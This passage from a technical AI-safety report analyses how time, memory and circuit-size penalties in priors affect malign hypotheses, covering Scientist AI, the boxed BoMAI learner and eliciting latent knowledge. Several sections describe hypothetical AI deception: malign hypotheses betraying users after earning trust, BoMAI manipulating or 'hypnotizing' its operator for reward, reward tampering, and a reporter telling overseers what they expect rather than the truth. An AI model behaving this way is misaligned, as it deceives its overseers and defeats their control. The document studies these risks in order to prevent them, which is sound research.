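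A lack of space, rather than time, seems to have caused this change. A model of a given size does about the same computation for each token whether it recalls a passage or applies a general pattern. The result therefore supports the earlier point that more data make a lookup table longer without lengthening a rule, but it is not evidence about time penalties.

Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens, so it has to predict most of its training text from patterns. A good theory of human text need not be that long, because a shorter program might predict equally well. But 29 billion bits is about 29,000 times the million bits assumed for the benign theory, so the true length could be far from that assumption.

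### Predicting what someone has worked out

Suppose a dispatcher sends emails that each list some addresses and then give the shortest route from the depot through all of them. With 12 addresses there are 479 million possible orders, so specifying the route without computing it takes about 29 bits. A standard method finds the shortest route through n addresses in about n^2 × 2^n steps.

With a penalty of c bits per step, computing the route is worthwhile only if the penalty for those steps is less than the cost of guessing:

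| Addresses | Cost of guessing | Steps to find the route | Computing is worthwhile if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15 bits | 16,000 | 0.0009 |
| 12 | 29 bits | 590,000 | 0.00005 |
| 20 | 61 bits | 419 million | 0.00000015 |
| 30 | 108 bits | 966 billion | 0.0000000001 |

The computation grows much faster than the number of bits it saves, so a per-step penalty rules out hard reasoning before easy reasoning. More data does not help, because each additional email adds both another saving and another penalty.

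A logarithmic penalty penalizes the same reasoning much less. Suppose the program for finding routes is 1,000 bits longer than one that guesses, and that guessing takes 100 steps per email. With 12 addresses, the longer program overtakes guessing after 36 emails if λ = 1 and after 79 if λ = 100. With 30 addresses and λ = 100, it overtakes guessing after only 41 emails, because each correct prediction saves more bits.

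A dispatcher would rarely find the exact shortest route through 30 addresses. Most people would group nearby addresses and accept a reasonable order. A theory that computed the shortest route would make wrong predictions, while one that followed the dispatcher's method would be faster and more accurate. If a theory includes people's methods, it should therefore seldom need much more computation to predict their conclusions than they used to reach them. But if the dispatcher used routing software, the theory may also have to reproduce the software's computation.

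A written result can also take much more work to produce than the text shows. A mathematician may spend a year finding a proof that takes an hour to check. A theory that only had to check proofs could run quickly, but a theory that has to predict each next line may have to find the proof itself.

### Information for a predictor with limited time

Finzi and colleagues separate what a time-limited predictor can learn from what it can only treat as noise. As with pseudorandom strings, they look for the time-limited model that minimizes the sum of its own length and the number of bits needed to encode the data with it. The length of that model is the data's "epiplexity", a measure of how much structure the data has. The number of bits needed to encode the data with the model is the time-bounded entropy, which measures the part that looks random.

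A file of random passwords has high entropy and almost no epiplexity. Program code and photographs of animals contain much more structure. Shuffling the pixels of a photograph destroys that structure and leaves data that no model can predict well.

The order of the data matters too. Suppose a page gives two random 500-digit primes and their product. If the primes come first, a predictor loses about 3,300 bits on them and can then multiply them to get the product. If the product comes first, a fast predictor loses about 3,300 bits on it, because it looks like a random number. The predictor then loses another 1,650 bits on the first prime, because no known method could factor the product on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time, and gets the second prime by division. The total loss is therefore about 5,000 bits when the product comes first and 3,300 when the primes do. With unlimited time,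 the order would make almost no difference.

Limited time can also make the best theory longer than the program that produced the data. Finzi and colleagues use the Game of Life as an example. A predictor with enough time can apply the game's short rules to every cell. A faster predictor has to learn about the objects that appear in the grid and how they behave. One such object, the glider, moves one cell diagonally every four steps. To find where it will be after 4 million steps, a program could update the 25 cells around it at each step, which takes 100 million updates, or divide the number of steps by four. A program that uses this shortcut would be longer because it would also have to describe gliders, other common objects and what happens when they collide.

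AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, is a similar case. The rules of the games and the training method are short, but the network that plays well is large.

This bears on Christiano's comparison between n bits of physics and N bits of fast approximations. A tighter time limit rules out more of the slow derivations, so the benign theory must store more of their results and grows longer. An agent that can derive some of those results within the limit then saves more length than it would under a looser limit.

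Researchers can estimate epiplexity from an ordinary training run by adding up how far the model's loss on each training token is above its final value. If the loss starts 3 bits per token above its final value and falls steadily to it over a billion tokens, the estimate is 1.5 billion bits. Finzi and colleagues caution that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee good performance on any given new task. The model may have learned structure that the task doesn't need, including the shortcuts discussed earlier.

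### Brains and physics

Hubinger's *Musings on the Speed Prior* gives reasons to expect a speed prior to suit human behavior but do badly on the physical world. The human brain has a lot of memory close at hand but is slow at long chains of steps, so the methods it can learn are mostly ones that a speed prior would favor. Physics seems to be the opposite. The equations of the Standard Model of particle physics fit on a page, but quantum mechanics is notoriously hard to simulate. Physicists know many faster methods that give nearly the same results, but Hubinger sees no evidence that nature uses them.

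Hubinger answers the point about physics by saying that larger things may follow a different pattern. Computation uses energy, so anything that evolved to save energy probably also computes efficiently. A speed prior might therefore predict people well even if it predicts particles poorly.

The brain argument depends on how the penalty measures time. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary widely, but 10^15 operations per second is a common middle figure. An hour of thought would then take about 2^62 operations, most of them in parallel. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, so the longest chain of steps in that hour is only about a million, or 2^20. An ordinary Turing machine works one step at a time, so a penalty on its running time would count all 2^62 operations.

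Suppose someone thinks for an hour and then writes a letter. A theory of the person's style loses 6,000 bits on the letter, and one that also simulates the hour of thought loses 4,000. With a penalty of c per step, the simulation scores better overall only if c is below about 6 × 10^−16. At λ = 1, the total penalty for its running time is about 62 bits, far less than the 2,000-bit reduction in loss. A faster theory might capture most of the same reasoning, since much of the brain's activity has nothing to do with the letter.

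Hubinger also doubts that the brain's way of learning would be desirable without the inborn features that produce human values. The comparison still suggests that a learner that strongly prefers speed can handle complex tasks, because people do. But nobody knows how much of human ability comes from this preference rather than from other features of the brain.

### The prior over theories in the Scientist AI proposal

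*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would explain data without pursuing goals. One part, the world model, would generate theories of cause and effect and weigh them against the data. The other, a neural network called the inference machine, would use those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question.

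The prior is close to Solomonoff's and has no explicit penalty for running time. Under the proposal, slow theories are still expected to lose weight because the system has limited computing power. To weigh a theory, the system needs the probability that the theory assigns to the data. Calculating this exactly would mean summing over every possibility the theory leaves open, so the inference machine estimates it. If a theory needs too much computation, the estimate will probably miss the few possibilities that are likely under the theory. The system then underestimates how well the theory fits the data, and the theory loses weight.

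In the paper's example, the equations of quantum physics can predict the behavior of small physical systems, but the calculations become too hard for large molecules, so the system would give more weight to approximate theories from chemistry. For still larger physical systems, it would prefer theories from biology. These theories are longer in total than the equations and apply to fewer cases, but the system can use them.

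The strength of this implicit penalty depends on the network's size, its training and the time it has to answer. The penalty should exclude a hypothesis that simulates a universe from its beginning, because no network could work out what such a hypothesis predicts. It would have much less effect on a directly coded agent whose reasoning takes little more computation than the predictions themselves. The penalty also weakens as computing power grows. The proposal presents this as an advantage, because the system's answers then approach those of the exact Bayesian calculation. But that calculation weighs hypotheses only by their length and fit to the data, so it doesn't penalize slow ones.

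The paper considers Christiano's argument and gives two reasons theories with hidden goals should lose. Adding even 10 bits of instructions for an agent would cut a theory's weight by a factor of 1,024, and the computation spent on secret plans would leave less for accurate predictions. Michael Cohen, a co-author, had used the same reasoning to compare methods A and B. The paper doesn't answer Christiano's reply that an agent could work out much of a theory instead of storing it, though it says the threat needs more research.

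Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the proposal mathematically in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They call for a broad, neutral prior, such as one that favors short descriptions of causal models. They treat limited computing power as a source of error in approximating the Bayesian answer, rather than adding a penalty for computation to the prior.

They also say the system should treat a statement in a document only as a record that a particular source said it at a particular time. Whether the statement is true is a separate, hidden variable that the system has to estimate. They expect theories with such variables to do well because one fact can explain what many people say. Suppose 1,000 documents give a chemical's melting point, which takes 10 bits to encode. Encoding every statement separately takes 10,000 bits. Storing the true value once, and allowing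 for errors in 1% of the documents, takes about 190.

The 2026 paper's main safety theorem limits the chance that training produces a network that departs from the Bayesian answer in a coordinated, harmful way, provided that training doesn't favor such networks too strongly. The theorem doesn't cover the danger of a malign prior, because it takes the Bayesian answer as its standard. The argument that this answer is itself safe enough to deploy rests on a separate assumption. If malign hypotheses had most of the weight, a network could match the Bayesian answer perfectly and still give those hypotheses' predictions.

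Bengio and colleagues argue in an appendix to the paper that if a malicious agent dominated the system's explanations of the data, users could discover it by asking for those explanations. They add that the system would predict the agent's harmful acts and withhold its own answer. This is plausible for a con artist who appears in the data, but an agent that chooses a hypothesis's predictions could also choose the explanations and harm predictions that the hypothesis gives. Bengio and colleagues also suggest that mechanisms capable of sustained harm make up only a small part of the space of causal models. Even so, a few very short hypotheses could have a large share of the prior weight.

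## Whether a safe and useful setting exists and how it could be found

A usable penalty has to keep a benign theory ahead of both shortcuts and malign hypotheses. Suppose a benign theory, a shortcut, and a malign hypothesis have all predicted the data equally well so far. Their ranking then depends only on their lengths and running times.

| Hypothesis | Length | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| General theory (benign) | 10,000 bits | 2^50 |
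| Shortcut | 12,000 bits | 2^30 |
| Malign hypothesis | 9,800 bits | 2^150 |

As before, the hypothesis with the lowest total of length and time penalty has the most weight. With a penalty of λ bits per doubling of running time, the general theory beats the malign hypothesis when

10,000 + 50λ < 9,800 + 150λ

which means that λ is above 2. It beats the shortcut when

10,000 + 50λ < 12,000 + 30λ

which means that λ is below 100. The usable range therefore runs from 2 to 100. Levin's λ = 1 is too weak, because the malign hypothesis then has a total of 9,950 against 10,050 for the general theory, and so 2^100 times the weight. Requiring a 20-bit lead over both rivals barely narrows the range, to between 2.2 and 99.

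### When the malign hypothesis is only twice as slow

Now suppose the malign hypothesis needs only 2^51 steps. It is still 200 bits shorter than the general theory but takes just one more doubling, so the general theory outweighs it only if λ is above 200. The shortcut already outweighs the general theory at a λ of 100, so no λ gives the general theory the most weight. The malign hypothesis has the most weight up to a λ of about 105, and the shortcut has the most above that.

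A per-step penalty can still rescue the general theory. The malign hypothesis takes 2^50 more steps than the general theory, so the general theory beats it when

c × 2^50 > 200

or when c is above about 1.8 × 10^−13 bits per step. The general theory takes almost exactly 2^50 more steps than the shortcut, so it beats the shortcut when

c × 2^50 < 2,000

or when c is below about 1.8 × 10^−12. The table gives the totals in bits.

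| Hypothesis | λ = 50 | λ = 150 | c = 5 × 10^−13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General theory | 12,500 | 17,500 | 10,563 |
| Shortcut | 13,500 | 16,500 | 12,000 |
| Malign hypothesis (2^51 steps) | 12,350 | 17,450 | 10,926 |

The two penalties give different results because a logarithmic penalty depends on the ratio between running times, while a per-step penalty depends on the difference. The general theory takes about a million times as many steps as the shortcut, and the malign hypothesis takes only twice as many as the general theory. The first gap is about 20 doublings and the second is one, but the two gaps are nearly equal when measured in steps.

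On a graph of length against running time, the general theory has a usable range only if its point lies below the straight line from the shortcut to the malign hypothesis. If the time axis is logarithmic, the line passes through 9,905 bits at 2^50 steps, so the general theory is 95 bits too long. If the axis counts steps, the line passes through about 10,900 bits, and the general theory is about 900 bits below it. As long as the shortcut is the fastest and longest of the three and the malign hypothesis is the slowest and shortest, a usable value of c exists whenever a usable value of λ does, but c can also have a usable value when λ has none, as in this example.

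That is an argument for per-step penalties, but they are harder to set. The usable values of c span only a factor of ten. On a machine that takes 1,000 times as many steps for everything, a c of 5 × 10^−13 would favor the shortcut, while the range for λ in the original example would stay the same. Choosing c requires knowing the running time of a good theory of people to within about a factor of ten, and nobody knows it that precisely.

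### BoMAI and its first prior

The learner that Dai, Christiano and Cohen argued about used a penalty of this kind. Cohen and colleagues call it BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. It is a reinforcement learner, a system that chooses actions to earn reward, and it runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types back a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. When the operator opens the door, the episode ends and BoMAI receives no further reward for that episode.

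BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximize reward in the current episode. The episode's rewards are final before those actions can affect anything outside the room, so gaining power in the outside world would not increase them.

This protects people only if outside events don't affect the reward under BoMAI's leading hypothesis. Another hypothesis could be that the reward is whatever number the computer's memory eventually holds, rather than what the operator typed. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both hypotheses fit every past episode perfectly. But a system acting on the memory hypothesis might try to trick the operator into starting a process, after leaving the room, that changes the stored number.

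Only the prior can break that tie. A hypothesis in which reward depends on later events has to simulate those events, so the first version of BoMAI penalized computation. It weighted each hypothesis by roughly 2^−K × β^ℓ, where K is the length of the shortest program that writes the hypothesis out and ℓ is the number of steps the hypothesis may take per episode.

Cohen could not use S_Kt unchanged because it penalizes total running time and so gives no weight to a world that runs forever. Filan and colleagues proved that a learner that averages over all hypotheses still predicts well, but Cohen writes in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* that the guarantees fail for a learner that acts only on its leading hypothesis. Limiting computation time per episode instead lets the true hypothesis keep a positive weight.

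### The precomputation objection

Christiano's objection applied to this first prior, under which a program could compute a lookup table in advance without penalty. For any realistic number of episodes, such a table would cancel the time penalty, and the choice between a malign hypothesis and a benign one would depend on description length alone.

Cohen replied that precomputation had come up during the design of the prior, but that how badly it affected behavior at finite times had not. The theorem concerned only the limit of infinitely many episodes, where the tables run out, so Cohen had chosen the more familiar measure of complexity.

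Cohen's repair, a smaller penalty on preparation, works as follows. If a program p has length L(p) and takes T(p) steps to write out a hypothesis, it contributes

2^−L(p) × β^(r × T(p))

to the hypothesis's weight. Here r is the relative rate for preparation. With Cohen's values of β = 0.9 and r = 1/20, a step during an episode adds 0.152 bits to the penalty and a step of preparation adds 0.0076.

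How large r must be depends on how much a table has to cover. BoMAI's actions affect what happens next, so a complete table needs an entry for every sequence of actions. With only two possible actions, ten actions per episode and 20 episodes, there are 2^200 sequences. Even a tiny r would put such a table at too great a disadvantage. r would need to be as high as 1/20 only if the program could somehow predict BoMAI's actions and simulate a single sequence.

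Christiano added that the program would also have to predict every random event in the observations. If each episode contains 100 unpredictable bits, a table for 20 episodes has to cover 2^2,000 combinations. Cohen welcomed this point but did not want a safety argument that would fail if the world were deterministic.

Another option was to base the prior on the length of the hypothesis itself instead of the length of a program that writes it out. Cohen at first rejected this because it amounts to favoring Turing machines with few states, and some very small machines are universal. A small universal machine can read random bits as a program and run it. Such a machine is a single hypothesis that behaves like an average over all programs, so malign programs inside it could combine their weight. Acting on only the leading hypothesis would then offer no protection against them.

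Even so, according to the edit notes to *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, the May 2019 revision switched to a prior that counts a machine's states, in response to Christiano's objection. In February 2020, the published version replaced that prior with one that Cohen called "totally different, and much better".

### Searching for a safe β

Dai asked whether any β makes BoMAI both safe and clever enough to answer hard questions, such as how to build a safe AI without BoMAI's restrictions. When β is very low, the leading hypothesis only guesses at random. As β rises, BoMAI becomes more capable and might at some point become unsafe. Dai thought there could be an intermediate range of β where the leading hypothesis was a good prediction method with no agent in it, but knew of no argument that such a range exists. Finding it would require adjusting β precisely, and a failed trial could be a disaster.

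Cohen's answer was to "approach from below". The designer would start with a β low enough that BoMAI is useless and harmless, then raise it gradually. A low β penalizes computation time heavily, so BoMAI would start with very fast, weak hypotheses and slowly be allowed ones that use more computation.

Dai replied that this direction was obvious but not sufficient. A designer who doesn't know how wide the safe range is could skip it entirely. In the example with the faster malign hypothesis, the usable values of c run from 1.8 × 10^−13 to 1.8 × 10^−12. A designer who halves c at each step will try at least three values in that range, but one who divides it by 100 could go from 10^−11, where the shortcut leads, to 10^−13, where the malign hypothesis leads.

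The far edge, where the malign hypothesis overtakes the general theory, would also be hard to notice. Both make the same predictions until the malign hypothesis has something to gain from a false one, so nothing visible changes, whereas the system starts handling cases it used to get wrong when the general theory overtakes the shortcut. Dai asked how anyone could tell how capable BoMAI would be just before it became unsafe. Cohen answered with some sketches of average effects and a different procedure.

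### Raising a floor on computation

In Cohen's procedure, β stays at a strong, safe setting. Once BoMAI has seen enough data for human-level performance to be possible, the designer excludes every hypothesis that uses fewer than s steps per episode. The floor s starts at 1 and rises by a factor of α after each episode, until BoMAI reaches human level.

It may seem strange to exclude the fastest hypotheses when slow ones are the danger. The invented example shows how it could work. Suppose the running times are steps per episode, the malign hypothesis takes 2^51 of them, and c is 10^−9, which is far too strong for the general theory to win unaided. A fast hypothesis can stay above the floor by wasting steps, which I will count as 20 extra bits of length. The totals in bits are:

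| Floor s | Shortcut | General theory | Malign hypothesis | Most weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,001 | 1,135,900 | 2,261,600 | Shortcut |
| 2^45 | 47,204 | 1,135,900 | 2,261,600 | Shortcut |
| 1.5 × 2^50 | 1,700,870 | 1,698,870 | 2,261,600 | General theory |
| 2^51 | 2,263,820 | 2,261,820 | 2,261,600 | Malign hypothesis |

Hypotheses that need fewer than s steps get nearly the same time penalty, and slower ones get a much larger penalty. The shortest hypothesis that can run in s steps therefore ranks highest, so the floor acts like a hard time limit that the designer slowly relaxes.

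The general theory leads while the floor is between about 2^50 and 2^51. The width of that window, a factor of 2, is the ratio of the malign hypothesis's running time to the general theory's, so any α below 2 is certain to land inside it. Cohen assumed that a malign hypothesis takes, on average, at least some constant factor longer than a benign one that uses the same simulation of the world. If so, some α comfortably above 1 should be safe.

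At α = 1.5, the floor is inside the window after the 86th and 87th increases, and the malign hypothesis takes over at the 88th. The operators would have two episodes to recognize human-level performance and stop. At α = 10, the floor jumps from 10^15, just below the window, to 10^16, well above it. If the malign hypothesis is only 10% slower than the general theory, as is possible under Christiano's argument about inner loops, α has to be below 1.1.

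Cohen's procedure replaces one unknown, the right β, with another, the smallest slowdown that any malign hypothesis must have. This slowdown is a ratio, which may be easier to reason about than an absolute running time. However, Cohen offered no proof and said the idea needed more careful thought.

### Why evidence outweighs a fixed penalty

BoMAI's time penalty does not grow from one episode to the next, because ℓ limits the steps in each episode. The advantage of better predictions does grow. Suppose an accurate hypothesis takes 10^15 more steps per episode than a crude one, and gains 100 bits on it in every episode:

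| c | Extra penalty on the accurate hypothesis | Episodes until it overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−12 | 1,000 bits | 10 |
| 10^−9 | 1 million bits | 10,000 |
| 10^−6 | 1 billion bits | 10 million |

For any β above zero, BoMAI eventually settles on the most accurate hypothesis available, even if that hypothesis is an exponentially slow simulation of quantum physics.

Dai found this troubling. If β changes only the timing, BoMAI at a low β will pass through increasingly complex approximations of physics, much as it would at a high β. Given enough episodes, whatever could make it unsafe at a high β might then make it unsafe at a low one.

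Cohen answered that the dangerous comparison is between two equally accurate hypotheses. No amount of data separates them, so whichever starts with the higher weight keeps it. A penalty on computation therefore has to outweigh simplicity rather than accuracy, since a shorter description is the only advantage a slower, equally accurate hypothesis can have.

In the example, the malign hypothesis is 200 bits shorter than the general theory and takes 2^50 more steps. If these are steps per episode, the general theory keeps more weight than the malign hypothesis whenever c is above 1.8 × 10^−13. Until the malign hypothesis makes a false prediction, this limit is the same however many episodes BoMAI has seen.

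The upper limit on c, which is set by the shortcut, rises as data accumulate if the data include cases that the shortcut gets wrong. Suppose the shortcut loses one bit per episode to the general theory. After n episodes, the general theory beats the shortcut when c × 2^50 is below 2,000 + n, so after 18,000 episodes the limit is ten times its starting value.

Evidence can even create a workable range of λ where none existed. With a logarithmic penalty on steps per episode, λ had to be above 200 for the general theory to beat the faster malign hypothesis and below 100 for it to beat the shortcut, so no value worked. After n episodes the upper limit becomes (2,000 + n)/20, which exceeds 200 once n exceeds 2,000. A designer with plenty of varied data can therefore use a much stronger penalty, but will wait longer for useful predictions.

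### One setting for every hypothesis

Dai was not yet satisfied, because a malign hypothesis could still be short enough to make up for its slowness. BoMAI at a low β would also go through many more hypotheses before reaching the true one, which gives malign ones more chances to come first. Dai thought that informal reasoning could not settle this and that they needed "the actual math".

Cohen pointed to the order of the quantifiers in the proof. Finding a separate β for each pair of hypotheses is easy, but the proof has to find a single β that works for all of the infinitely many pairs. If one pair needs c to be at least 1, the next needs 2, the next 3 and so on, no single c works for every pair. Cohen's theorem gives one β for all hypotheses, so the extra chances are not a problem. But the theorem relies on assumptions about which hypotheses are short, and in the same discussion Cohen wondered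 whether one of these assumptions needed to say "for sufficiently small β".

The theorem also does not establish when safety begins. Christiano noted that it allows agents inside hypotheses to cause trouble any finite number of times. Dai asked for a bound on how long it would take them to stop. Cohen had no bound, but did not think the time would be impractically long.

As a precaution, Cohen suggested letting a human choose all the actions for a long first stretch of episodes. If the stretch is long enough, the hypothesis about tampered memory will no longer be the leading one when BoMAI takes control. BoMAI's leading hypothesis could still be inaccurate for a while, but Cohen argued that during this period it would "be confused to be dangerous", like a self-driving car that misreads the road. Extending the first stretch doesn't remove this period, because BoMAI has to learn what follows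 from its own actions as well as the human's.

Cohen also suggested limiting the learner to hypotheses that take at most k steps, so that the guarantee would apply earlier. The best approximation to the world within k steps could then replace the true world in the proof, and BoMAI would reach that approximation much sooner. Cohen expected the system to be intelligent enough for practical purposes once k exceeds the computing power of a human brain. Cohen labeled the status of this argument "shady". If the argument failed while β was at a safe value, the system would be useless rather than dangerous.

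### Penalizing memory instead of time

In the published version of BoMAI, Cohen and colleagues penalize the memory that a hypothesis uses during an episode, not its computation time. Each hypothesis is a Turing machine with two work tapes, one with ℓ cells and one without limit. During an episode, the machine can't move along the unlimited tape. Between episodes, it can use both tapes for any length of time, but it can't output anything. The penalty multiplies the hypothesis's weight by β for each of the ℓ cells.

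An accurate hypothesis can pause its simulation of the outside world while the door is closed, then simulate the missed events on the unlimited tape after the episode. A hypothesis in which the reward depends on outside events has to track those events during the episode, which should take extra tape cells.

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* gives the full formula. A machine with S states and ℓ cells has a weight proportional to

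β^(ℓ + log2 S) / (S^2 × N_S)

where N_S is the number of machines with S states. The log2 S term is there because a machine can also store information in its current state. Doubling the number of states stores one more bit, the same as adding a cell. Dividing by N_S gives less weight to machines with many states, since there are exponentially more of them.

This prior also penalizes precomputation. A program can still prepare a table of answers in advance, but during the episode the table must either take up cells on the limited tape or make the machine much larger, and both lower the program's weight.

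### The theorem

Cohen and colleagues call a hypothesis "benign" if its reward does not depend on outside events that the current episode's actions caused. I will call a hypothesis that fails their test "outside-dependent", because elsewhere in this report "benign" concerns whether an agent chooses the predictions.

The Space Requirements Assumption is that every outside-dependent hypothesis that is accurate enough from some episode onward uses more memory than the true world-model. Under this assumption, the safety theorem guarantees that as β approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI's leading hypothesis is never outside-dependent from some point on approaches 1.

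The proof groups every hypothesis that uses more memory than the true one into one combined hypothesis. If the true hypothesis starts with more than C times the combined weight of this group, the chance that members of the group return to first place infinitely often is less than 1/C. Choosing a small enough β makes C as large as desired. So with high probability, the leading hypothesis eventually uses no more memory than the true one. It also becomes accurate, by an earlier theorem of Hutter's. Under the assumption, a hypothesis that is accurate and uses no more memory than the true one can't be outside-dependent.

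A companion theorem covers usefulness. A human mentor sometimes chooses BoMAI's actions, more often when BoMAI expects to learn from it. The chance that the mentor chooses falls toward zero, and BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. Both results hold for every β above zero, provided the true world-model and the mentor's way of acting are among the hypotheses. The answer to Dai's question is therefore yes in the limit, because any β small enough to be safe is also eventually useful.

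"Eventually" could be a very long time. Suppose the part of the prior that does not depend on memory gives the true hypothesis a weight of 2^−1,000,000. Hypotheses that use even one more cell could be up to a million bits ahead before the memory penalty is applied. For the true hypothesis to have more than 1,000 times their combined weight, as the proof requires for a 99.9% guarantee, the penalty has to be about 1,000,010 bits per cell. If the true hypothesis needs a billion more cells than a cruder hypothesis, it starts about 10^15 bits behind. If it gains 1,000 bits per episode, it needs a trillion episodes to catch up. A much weaker penalty might be enough in practice, but we can't tell from the theorem.

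BoMAI would also be useful only in a limited sense. The operator decides the reward, so BoMAI learns to give convincing answers, which need not be correct. Dai thought it more than 90% likely that, with long enough conversations, the best way to earn reward would be hypnosis or something like it, such as talking the operator into a worldview that favors generous rewards. Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI may deceive the operator, but they argue that people can fix this by trial and error, because a system with no goals in the outside world won't cause a catastrophe in the meantime.

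Penalizing memory instead of computation time weakens the protection against malign hypotheses, because the published prior doesn't penalize anything that happens between episodes. A simulated civilization could evolve between episodes, study the operator, decide whether to betray the user yet, and then load its chosen predictions onto the limited tape. During the episode, it might need no more cells than an honest hypothesis, so before any betrayal, description length would again decide between them. The convergence theorem still ensures that a hypothesis can't keep making false predictions that BoMAI's own actions test, but a few such predictions might be enough for a malign agent.

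### How the memory assumption fared

The assumption is open to question even for the hypotheses it was meant to exclude. David Krueger objected to the earlier, time-based version on the grounds that an operator thinks about the future when deciding what to type. A hypothesis may have to simulate those thoughts to predict the operator, and it could reuse them as a rough simulation of the outside world. Cohen replied that the operator won't think of everything that matters for later episodes, so simulating the outside world would still take some extra computation. Krueger's objection also applies to memory, because a detailed model of a person already contains much of what that person knows about the outside world. Simulating that world may therefore need few extra memory cells.

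Cohen and colleagues ran a small empirical test of the general idea that modeling a larger environment takes more memory. They used the September 2019 public leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated control tasks. For each task, they looked at the neural-network agents that scored above the median and picked the one whose widest hidden layer was smallest. They used that layer's width as a stand-in for memory, and the number of variables describing the task's state as a stand-in for the size of the environment. They left out tasks where the agent sees raw pixels.

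| Task | State variables | Widest layer |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCarContinuous | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| Cartpole | 4 | 24 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 64 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 8 | 128 |
| Walker2d | 11 | 64 |
| Ant | 11 | 110 |
| BipedalWalker | 24 | 400 |
| BipedalWalkerHardcore | 24 | 1,600 |

The trend is clear, with a rank correlation of about 0.9, but width also varies a good deal between tasks of the same size. BipedalWalkerHardcore has as many state variables as BipedalWalker but a layer four times as wide, so difficulty seems to matter too.

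Programmers chose the widths, often by habit, and nobody on the leaderboard was trying to minimize memory use. A network can also do well at a control task without modeling the whole environment. The assumption concerns a narrower comparison, between a model of a room and a model of the same room plus the world around it. Cohen and colleagues say the next step would be to compare environments where one strictly contains the other, but they found no existing data for this. They offer the ten tasks mainly to show that researchers can test the assumption.

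## Circuit size and search budgets in place of a chosen constant

Cohen's design requires choosing a value for β, and the other penalties require choosing a λ, a c or a time limit. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger suggests avoiding this choice by counting logic gates. A Boolean circuit is a fixed network of gates, each of which combines two bits into one. A circuit-size prior gives more weight to circuits with fewer gates.

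A circuit's description has to give each gate's type and the sources of its two inputs, which takes about 24 bits per gate if there are 16 types and 1,000 wires to choose from. Each gate also adds one operation to the computation every time the circuit runs. A circuit has no loops, so an instruction that a program repeats 100 times becomes 100 copies of the same gates. Description length and running time therefore become nearly the same quantity, and the designer doesn't have to choose how much weight to give one relative to the other.

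Hubinger considers penalizing circuit size the best solution to the tuning problem. The number of gates is a kind of description length, so the weights can have a finite sum without a separate length penalty. However, the penalty per gate must be large enough to account for the gate's whole description, because each added gate multiplies the number of possible circuits by much more than 2.

### The balance that gate counting implies

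Hubinger admits it isn't clear why circuit size would strike the right balance between length and time, but has no strong reason to think it wouldn't. Circuit size implies an extremely strict penalty on time. If each step of a program becomes about one gate, c is at least one bit per step, applied to the time for a single answer.

In the example with the faster malign hypothesis, the general theory had the most weight only when c was between 1.8 × 10^−13 and 1.8 × 10^−12. As circuits, the general theory would need about 10^15 gates and the shortcut about 10^9, so the theory would have to save about 10^15 bits through better predictions to overtake the shortcut. The 15 trillion tokens in the training set mentioned earlier come to only about 2.6 × 10^14 bits, even at 17 bits per token. A penalty on circuit size would easily exclude a simulated universe that takes 2^399 steps, but it might also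 exclude every accurate theory of people.

A penalty on circuit size also counts heavily against lookup tables, because a circuit needs gates for every entry, while a program can jump to a single entry. A table of 29,400 multiplication problems takes at least 29,400 gates, while a circuit that multiplies a three-digit number by a two-digit one takes about 400.

Shortcuts do better under a circuit-size prior. Hubinger expects such a prior to handle the colliding spheres correctly at new positions within a local region, but a circuit that leaves out distant pairs of spheres still needs fewer gates. Every circuit is an unrolled program, so the loop that counts 1s and its unrolled version become the same circuit, which accepts inputs of only one length.

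### Depth and the length of wires

A prior can instead penalize a circuit's depth, which is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. Depth measures how long the circuit takes to run when its gates work in parallel wherever possible, so extra gates increase the penalty only if they lengthen the longest path.

Penalizing depth penalizes lookup tables much less. A circuit can find one of n entries through a series of two-way choices that each halve the number of candidates, so its depth is proportional to log2 n. Finding one entry among a million takes only 20 choices.

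A commenter on the essay pointed out an exception to Hubinger's claim that a strong enough penalty on depth leads to memorization. A circuit can tell whether a number is odd by reading its last bit, so its depth stays the same however many numbers there are, while a lookup table gets deeper as it grows. Hubinger replied that realistic tasks surely need more than logarithmic depth. The commenter answered that an agent receives new data about as fast as it can process them. A table covering every possible k-bit input has 2^k entries and needs k binary choices to find one, so it also gets deeper with each new bit.

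The commenter proposed charging for the time a physical circuit would take. In the simplest version, gates and wires fill three-dimensional space without overlapping, and a signal takes longer to travel along a longer wire. A table of n entries needs a volume proportional to n, so its signals have to travel a distance proportional to the cube root of n. If the need to remove heat limits the number of gates within a radius r to about r^2, the distance grows with the square root instead. Ignoring constant factors, the delays are:

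| Entries | Depth alone | Wires in a solid cube | Wires with a heat limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 30 | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| 1 trillion | 40 | 10,000 | 1 million |

Hubinger thought a penalty on physical delay was basically a circuit-size prior, but the commenter listed some differences. A circuit-size prior favors a circuit with one gate fewer even if it is ten times as deep, while a delay penalty usually favors the shallower one. The delay penalty also tends to favor two simple circuits over one tangled circuit of about the same total size, because their wires can be shorter. The commenter guessed that this preference would help a learner break problems into parts, but had not tested it.

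### Reading off an answer or imitating a person

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), which Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Xu wrote for the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, sets out a test case for penalties on computation. In it, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show. Another part, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

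Two very different reporters could do equally well in training. A direct translator reads the answer from the predictor's own representation of the diamond. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers agree whenever people can judge the situation correctly. If a thief makes the camera show a false picture, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

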